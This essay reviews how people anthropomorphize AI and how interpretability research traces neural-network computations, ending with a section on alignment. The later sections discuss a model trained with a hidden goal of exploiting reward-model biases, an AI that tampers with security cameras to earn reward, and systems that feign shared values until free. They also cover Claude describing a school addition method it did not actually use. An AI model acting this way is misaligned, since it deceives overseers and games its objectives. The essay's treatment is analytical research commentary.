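The discovery that networks use faint but predictive patterns in photographs gave some support to Berreby's hope that machines might reveal things people miss. Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Houston, asks how anyone could tell whether such a pattern is real.

Buckner argues that researchers have posed the question badly by asking only whether the patterns are signal or noise. Signal processing has another category, the artifact, which the method of observation produces but which can still be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light is coming from, though there is no flare in the scene. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot accurately marks where the jump is, but not its height. He also describes cycling through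 a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura. The aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, even though it wasn't a feature of the forest.

Many birds have an extra kind of color-detecting cell and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Those contrasts may explain why a mating display works, so a science of birds that left them out would be incomplete. The example resembles Clune's bee and shows why people can't dismiss a pattern merely because they can't see it.

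Buckner proposes several ways to tell whether a pattern is an artifact. Researchers can find out which design choices produce which patterns, as engineers did when they traced checkerboard marks in generated images to one step of the process. They can look for the same pattern with very different methods, since an artifact of one method should not turn up in the others. They can also check whether acting on the pattern changes anything. If altering a pattern that a network found in a protein let chemists control how the protein folds, it would be hard to call the pattern an artifact.

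The faint patterns in photographs do poorly on the second of these tests. Li and colleagues found that the patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways than to networks trained on labeled pictures. Whether a pattern counts as an artifact also depends on what people want it for, as Buckner acknowledges, so no test will settle the matter permanently. Berreby's hope is reasonable, but it needs a separate check for each pattern, which a network's accuracy doesn't provide.

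### How people predict what AI will do

Sendhil Mullainathan, who argued in 2015 that people expect human-like thinking from machines that do human jobs, later helped measure how people form such expectations. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies language models, the neural networks that are trained to predict text and underlie today's chatbots. The researchers asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They call the way people revise their estimates after seeing the other answer the "human generalization function". They collected 18,972 examples of these revisions across 79 kinds of task.

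This matters because people decide what to use a model for. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. But someone who sees it do multivariable calculus will probably use it for single-variable calculus too, and so may get more wrong answers than they would with the first model.

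Vafa and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in eight real models. When wrong answers mattered no more than missed opportunities, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When a user would need to be 99 percent sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 fitted worst. The difference was tiny, though, at 0.379 against 0.381 to 0.392 for the others, and the scores came from a statistical model of people's answers. All eight models are now old, but the way people generalize has probably changed less than the models have.

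One likely reason people misread AI is that they judge difficulty by their own standards. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, used 414 school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how many people got each problem wrong. People asked to predict its answers still expected it to fail more often on problems that people find hard. Their predictions of success fell with difficulty about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a human test-taker (slopes of 0.32 and 0.65), but the correct slope for ChatGPT was about zero. They allowed for the program being different from a person, but not enough. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

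An experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux also directly tested Berreby's advice to stop humanizing machines. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI and saw each result. People got 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66 percent of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to the person and the hard ones to the AI. For some participants the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, while for others it was a plain "black box". Of those who had the humanlike AI, 55 percent settled on the best policy and 34 percent gave every problem to the AI, compared with 73 and 15 percent of those who had the black box. The result favors Berreby, though the groups were small, at just under 60 people each.

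Treating AI as human can also make people too suspicious of it. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents real answers that other parents had rated equally useless. Some answers missed the question in an understandable way, as if a parent had asked which car seat to buy and been told where to install it. Others missed it bizarrely, as if the same parent had been told about baby food. After seeing the bizarre mistakes, 39 percent of people chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 percent after the understandable ones. But the chatbot was highly accurate overall, and its odd mistakes were a poor guide to the rest of its answers.

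This finding is awkward for Berreby, because much of the alarm that network errors cause in his essay comes from judging them by a human standard. A person who mistook wavy lines for a starfish would probably be seriously ill and couldn't be trusted with other tasks, such as driving a bus. Drawing the same conclusion about a network that makes this mistake assumes that its abilities are linked as a person's are.

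People misjudge AI's preferences as well as its abilities. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), people made choices about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also tended to predict that it would choose as they had. People with more experience of AI predicted no better.

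The researchers describe both errors in one formula. Let $a$ be the choice a person would make, $\bar a$ the average person's choice, and $b$ the amount by which the AI's choice differs from that average. The AI actually chooses $\bar a + b$, but the person expects

$$\rho a + (1-\rho)\bar a + r b,$$

where $\rho$ is how far they project their own tastes onto the AI and $r$ is how much of its real bias they notice. Someone with $\rho = r = \tfrac12$ sees only half of the gap between the AI's choice and their own. If the harm grows with the square of the gap, as He and colleagues assume in their model of delegation, that person expects a quarter of the real harm and will hand over too many decisions. Making the AI less biased can then leave people worse off, because it tempts them to delegate decisions that they would have handled better themselves.

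He and colleagues found that people project their own tastes onto other people about as much as onto AI, but predict other people far more accurately. Projection works well between people because they are alike.

### The case for human comparisons

Barocas told Berreby that even the people who write algorithms want to humanize them, and their papers support his claim. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) looked for anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things that aren't human, in more than 200,000 computer science abstracts. They hid the word for a system in a sentence and used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it". The share of abstracts with at least one anthropomorphic sentence rose from 34 percent in January 2023 to 40 percent in December 2024. Among papers about large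 language models, it rose from just over 40 percent to 48 percent.

The count measures how researchers write, which may differ from what they believe. Ibrahim and Cheng argue that the habit still narrows what researchers try. Most language models read text in word-like pieces, for example, although reading raw bytes may help them cope with misspellings. Models usually reason in written sentences, but they could pass along their internal numbers without turning them into words. Ibrahim and Cheng don't ask researchers to give up human comparisons, however, which they credit with major advances, including having a model work through a problem step by step.

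There is also good reason to think the comparisons suit language models better than they suited the classifiers of 2015. Those classifiers learned from labeled photographs, but a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and predicting what an angry customer will write next takes some grasp of how angry customers behave. Building on this, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, someone using a chatbot is dealing with something like a character in a story the model is writing. The three researchers therefore recommend "anthropomorphic reasoning about AI psychology", which is nearly the opposite of Berreby's advice. Olah was one of the Google researchers whose pictures from inside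 a network Berreby described in 2015.

The account explains some puzzling behavior. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, reports that the company's Claude model once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A character drawn from human writing might well say this, though no developer would have wanted it to.

*LLMs roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of this but calls the Assistant "weird". It argues that the major companies other than Anthropic have made almost no effort to give the Assistant a coherent character. They asked for cheerful, helpful behavior that would never embarrass them, and left the model to work out what sort of person acts like that. If so, knowing how people behave helps predict the Assistant only to the extent that its character is coherent.

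The experiments on prediction also suggest that knowing a character tells people more about its manner than about the abilities of the program that produces it, just as a convincing surgeon in a novel doesn't show that the novelist can operate. A model's explanation of its arithmetic may even describe the method taught in schools when the model reached the answer another way. The findings about GPT-4o's choices are harder to reconcile with Marks and colleagues' advice, because a character's preferences are what comparisons with humans should predict. Perhaps people compared the Assistant with themselves or an average person instead of asking how a cautious, eager-to-please assistant would choose. That question would make the comparison more useful, but answering it would take more thought than people usually give such comparisons.

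### Seeing double

Many people go further and believe the machine has a mind. Madeline Reinecke, writing on a University of Oxford ethics blog, recalls how the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that a language model called LaMDA was sentient. She argues that ordinary human psychology makes such impressions common and "perhaps even irresistible". Researchers have also given chatbots standard personality tests to see whether training gives them traits. Science News' *Are AI chatbot 'personalities' in the eye of the beholder?* reports that this question has exposed a rift over what chatbots are for.

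Berreby's own view has shifted in the same direction. In 2015 he described humanizing as a false assumption that people should drop. In September 2024 he wrote on his podcast's page that people "often see double when they see a robot", knowing it is metal and plastic but also thinking it might be sad after working so hard. He compared this to watching *Beetlejuice* and seeing both the character and the actor, Michael Keaton. In February 2025 he said the same of any sophisticated AI and asked how much control people have over the experience. In one incident he discussed, users of a mental health service rated messages from GPT-3 highly until they learned that a machine had written them.

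In May 2025, after meeting a humanoid robot called Ameca at a robotics conference, Berreby predicted that people would keep treating robots as "representations of people", like puppets or characters in novels. Neuroscience News reports a study with a similar conclusion about chatbots. According to one of its researchers, people enjoy a made-up companion but have few qualms about switching it off.

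This picture is more realistic than the essay's because it allows for people who know what a machine is and still respond to it as a character. But it is also more hopeful than the experiments justify. The people who misjudged ChatGPT's mathematics knew they were predicting a machine, and knowing this corrected only about half of the error. Berreby expects the illusion to be harder to resist with chatbots than with robots. A chatbot's message looks just like one from a friend, whereas the robot Ameca has gray rubber skin and an eerily calm voice.

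## Looking inside neural networks, and what it means for alignment

Berreby combines several claims when he says that nobody can find out why a network gives a strange answer. He writes in Nautilus that people can readily follow only the input and output layers. The hidden layers between them perform so many operations that nobody can, in practice, isolate what a single unit contributes to the result. Knowing what a unit responds to doesn't reveal its role either, so finding that some units respond to the outline of a face wouldn't show what part they play in deciding whose face it is.

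Berreby's claim about single units is too strong as worded. A researcher can switch off one unit, run the network again and see exactly how the answer changes. But the change depends on what all the other units are doing, so a thousand such tests may not explain how the network reaches its answer. Berreby also writes that much of the processing happens in "the ever-changing connections among neurons", which is wrong for a trained classifier. After training, the connections stay fixed, and only the activity passing through them changes from one picture to the next. That makes a network easier to study than a brain, because a researcher can repeat a test on an identical copy as often as necessary.

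Clune, who compared the network to an economy, was more hopeful than the essay as a whole. "Just because you can't understand everything doesn't mean you can't understand anything," he told Berreby. He thought researchers might have reached "an Alan Greenspan level of understanding" (Greenspan once headed the US central bank), but not a physicist's. An economist can say that higher interest rates will probably slow inflation without knowing what any one shop will charge. That kind of knowledge is useful in normal times but least reliable in a crisis, when Berreby most wants AI to be predictable.

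### Two methods from 2015

Berreby describes two attempts to see inside a network, both from June 2015. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) presents the Google method, whose pictures became famous as "Deep Dream". The researchers ran a photograph through a classifier, chose one layer, changed the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had detected, and then repeated the process on the result. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each round made it more birdlike, which strengthened the layer's response to birds, until a detailed bird appeared in the sky. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments because their units respond to edges, while higher layers produced whole objects.

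The pictures suggest which patterns a layer responds to, but they don't show what the rest of the network does with those patterns. They also depend on the starting photograph and on the training pictures. One network was trained mostly on pictures of animals, so it turned clouds into animals. Mordvintsev and colleagues claimed only that the method gives "a qualitative sense" of how abstract a layer's patterns are.

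Their post also contains a simpler experiment that Berreby leaves out, though it bears directly on his argument. The researchers chose a label instead of a layer, started from random noise, and adjusted the picture toward whatever the network would give that label. The pictures for "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm. The network had apparently learned the arm as part of the object, perhaps because every dumbbell in its training pictures was being lifted by someone. In this case people found out roughly what was wrong with a network's rule, and they could try to correct it by adding photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor.

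*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes the other method, software that displays the response of every unit while someone moves objects in front of a webcam. The researchers used it on a network almost identical to AlexNet, which has about 60 million adjustable numbers. For each of the 256 detectors in one layer, the software draws a small map of where in the picture the detector is responding. Detector 151 responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, even when the size, pose or lighting changed. "Face" was not one of the network's 1,000 training categories. The detector seems to have developed because finding a face helps to identify other things.

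Another detector responded most strongly to dog faces, and the nine training pictures that activated it most contained no flowers. In a live test, however, it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. Anyone who had seen only the nine pictures would have called it a dog-face detector. Berreby warned that knowing what a unit responds to doesn't reveal its purpose. This example suggests a more basic problem, that people can easily be wrong about what the unit responds to.

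The software also showed that the network's last three layers were more sensitive to noise than the others. When the camera showed a person and nothing from the 1,000 categories, electronic noise from the webcam made the final scores jump around, but the face detector and other detectors in its layer stayed much more stable.

Yosinski and colleagues also improved the method of drawing what a unit responds to. If $a(x)$ is the unit's response to a picture $x$, each round replaces the picture with

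$$r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right).$$

The derivative gives the change to each pixel that raises the response fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The function $r$ then makes the picture a little more natural, for example by blurring it or shrinking extreme values. Without $r$, the process tends to produce unrecognizable patterns much like the fooling images. With a good choice of $r$, people could nearly always guess the category from a set of the pictures.

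Yosinski and colleagues concluded that their network had learned more about a jaguar than the fooling images had suggested. Those images implied that a classifier learns only what it needs to tell categories apart, such as the jaguar's spots, and ignores its four legs. Yosinski and colleagues thought their network had learned something about the legs too, and that earlier attempts to show this had used too weak a constraint. But they chose their settings by looking through the results of 300 combinations, so the pictures are clear partly because of human selection.

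### From single units to circuits

Chris Olah was an intern at Google when he helped write the Deep Dream post, and he was involved in much of the later work on interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes. *Feature Visualization* (2017) used generated pictures to show how a classifier builds up its responses over many layers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) describes how researchers came to use the techniques behind Deep Dream to show what individual units do.

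Single units turned out to be a poor guide, however. Many do several unrelated jobs, like the detector for dogs and flowers. The usual explanation is "superposition", which means that a network represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over several of them. A small example shows how this is possible. Two numbers can store three concepts as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

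$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To check for the first concept, a later unit multiplies each number in the stored pair by the matching number in $v_1$ and adds the products. The sum is 1 if the first concept is present and $-\tfrac12$ if either of the others is. Many units replace negative numbers with zero, which removes the false signal. The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But a researcher who looks only at the first number in the pair can't tell the other two concepts apart, because both give $-\tfrac12$.

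Researchers therefore began to look for "features", patterns of activity across many units that often match a recognizable concept. Olah moved to Anthropic, and *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company built on its earlier work on features to graph the steps between a prompt and an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, including Olah, used these graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The method has three main steps.

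1. The researchers train a replacement model, which imitates the original but uses 30 million features in place of many of its units.
2. They run a prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the final answer. They then remove the weak links and group related features by hand.
3. They go back to the original model, suppress or swap a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

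The links in the graph address Berreby's point about faces, because they show what a feature does in a particular calculation as well as what it responds to.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Given the prompt "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that it reaches this answer by two parallel paths.

One path estimates the answer. Features for adding "something near 57" feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92". The other path works out only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate what the researchers call a lookup table feature, which works like an entry in a memorized addition table and leads to "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give 95. Because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, the estimate can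 be off by almost five without causing a mistake.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced the answer to this longer prompt and found the same features and the same two paths. Their explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training text contains many descriptions of carrying the 1, so the model can reproduce one, but nothing in training required the description to match the model's own calculation.

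The same lookup feature was active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal Polymer, the model has to predict the year of publication. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 helps supply the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. This is strong evidence that the feature is labeled correctly.

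A feature's effect can also depend on context. When a model computes $(4+5) \times 3$, the features for $4+5$ push it toward answering 9. If other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the $4+5$ features also pass the 9 on to the next step, and the model answers 27. Berreby was therefore right that a unit's response doesn't reveal its role, but too pessimistic in suggesting that researchers could not discover the role by other means.

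The model adds by combining a rough guess with an exact last digit. Few people would add this way, but anyone can follow it once someone explains it. The method is also only partly odd, since people memorize sums of single digits too.

### How much the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. Even in those, they say, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model is an imperfect copy, and the graphs represent the differences as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given how the model moves information between words. When the model had to name the opposite of "small", a crucial step seemed to happen in that part of the process, so the graph could not show it.

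These gaps matter most for safety. Anthropic argues that seeing a model's mechanisms would let people check whether it is aligned with human values. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model with a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. Features for those biases were active in every chat-formatted conversation, even when the subject had nothing to do with them. An auditor who found such features would have good reason to investigate further.

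The researchers warn that finding nothing should only slightly reduce anyone's suspicion that a model is dangerous, because their method would very likely miss the computation that mattered. They describe the remaining gaps as "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that powerful AI is safe, and they expect to replace the method with something quite different. In 2025, researchers could sometimes explain why a model gave an answer, but they could not rule out a strange failure they had not yet seen. Berreby made a similar point in 2015.

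### When a system maximizes a learned score

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, including in situations that training did not cover. Berreby does not discuss it, but his demand that AI systems fail predictably is close to a concern of alignment researchers. A learned concept can match the human one in ordinary cases and differ from it elsewhere, as the network's concept of a dumbbell probably did. Alignment researchers worry that the same can happen with an AI's goals, where the stakes are higher. For example, a company might train an AI to keep a building secure by rewarding it whenever the cameras show that all is well. If the building is always secure when it looks secure in training, the AI earns the same rewards whether it learns to keep the building secure or to make it look secure on camera. Once the AI can tamper with the cameras, it can achieve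 the second goal without the first.

How much harm such a mismatch does depends on how the system uses what it has learned. Let $V(x)$ be the true value of an outcome $x$ and $S(x)$ a learned score that is meant to match it. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\epsilon$. If $x_S$ is the outcome with the highest score and $x_V$ is the best outcome, then

$$V(x_S) \ge S(x_S) - \epsilon \ge S(x_V) - \epsilon \ge V(x_V) - 2\epsilon.$$

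Choosing the highest score therefore loses at most $2\epsilon$. Training doesn't guarantee this bound, because it tests the score only on examples. Suppose a score is accurate except on one outcome in a million, which it rates far too highly. A thousand random draws have about a 0.1 percent chance of including one of these errors, but a thorough search for the highest score will find one every time.

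The search behind the fooling images found errors of this kind when it looked for the highest "starfish" score and returned wavy lines. It could produce a bad result without being hostile, just by being good at finding high scores.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives a reason to be less worried in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who had argued that human value is fragile. He suggested that an AI that learned everything people care about except boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace points out that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, yet networks trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. She shows eight generated faces, not cherry-picked, and all look normal,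 though she admits she once saw one made of "neon green goo". People who write down their values from memory can forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory can forget the nose. A network that learns from a lot of data makes smaller errors of a different kind.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that he would be impressed when the picture a network rates most facelike looks human. A face generator produces samples, so it only has to make typical faces. An AI pursuing a goal looks for plans that score as highly as possible, just as the search that produced the fooling images looked for high-scoring pictures.

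Grace's defenders answered that nobody has to use a network that way. Many image generators combine a score for the requested subject with a model of what realistic pictures look like, and they work well. Yosinski and colleagues' pictures support this, because the function $r$ helped turn meaningless patterns into recognizable animals without changing the classifier. Her defenders also thought a picture designed to excite a person's face-detecting circuits as much as possible would probably look bizarre. If so, failing under extreme search doesn't show that a network has learned the wrong concept.

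The critics' best answer is that staying close to familiar examples limits what a system can achieve. This matters little for faces, since people want the pictures to look ordinary. But a cure for a disease that nobody can treat has to differ from everything in the training data, and the further a system moves from that data, the less reason there is to trust its score. People can also check a face at a glance, while a terrible plan may look excellent to them.

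Grace is right that networks can learn complicated human concepts without leaving out an obvious part, and fooling images don't refute that. But her argument is about what a network has learned, and the danger comes from searching hard for whatever the network scores highest. She also sets aside the possibility of a system that pretends to share its makers' values until it is free to act on its own. She accepts that such a system's real values could be almost anything, and a close match in training would not be reassuring.

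### Whether AI minds are alien

Berreby compared neural networks' answers to those of an extraterrestrial, and alignment researchers disagree about how alien later systems are. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it, and that training gives them little control over the goals a system ends up with. They expect a sufficiently powerful AI to have strange goals that leave no room for people, even if it sounds human in conversation.

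The opposing camp argues that language models are descended from human thought, and so are much less alien than a visitor from another planet would be. The models learn from human writing, and training one network on another's output usually copies something of the original. Defenders of this view also point out that the models share some human biases and seem to represent language in ways that resemble brain activity. The persona selection model, with its humanlike Assistant character, fits this view fairly well.

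*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a 2023 post, argues that a system can predict something well without working the same way. A programmer, for example, can predict what a short program will print without imitating each step of the processor that runs it. The post also raises the question of whether a language model trained on an alien civilization's internet would be more like the aliens or like the language models people have built. If it would be more like the other models, then a system may learn to use human words from human text without coming to think like a human.

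In the comments, one reader lists about fifteen papers that compare language models with human brains, many using recordings of brain activity. The post's author replies that these papers show a likeness to the parts of the brain that process language, not to human thought as a whole. Both claims could be correct. Claude's arithmetic is also only partly humanlike. It uses a memorized table, much as a person does, but in parallel it makes an estimate in a way that schools don't teach. Lindsey and colleagues describe AI as an intelligence "reminiscent of our own" in some ways "but entirely alien in others".

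Even a close likeness to humans would not guarantee that the systems are safe. People have nearly the same kind of brain as one another and still deceive, rob and kill, as some defenders of the human-like view concede. But the likeness would make it easier to predict how a system will fail, since people have long experience of human failings and very little of any other kind.

The 2015 classifiers made obviously strange mistakes, such as calling static a cheetah. Language models make many mistakes that a distracted person might make, and the post's author warns that as the models improve, it will become more tempting to read such resemblances as human thinking. The author doubts that comparing errors could settle whether models think like people without studying the mechanisms that produce those errors. Claude's explanation of how it adds supports that doubt, since anyone who relied on it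 would wrongly conclude that the model uses the method taught in school.
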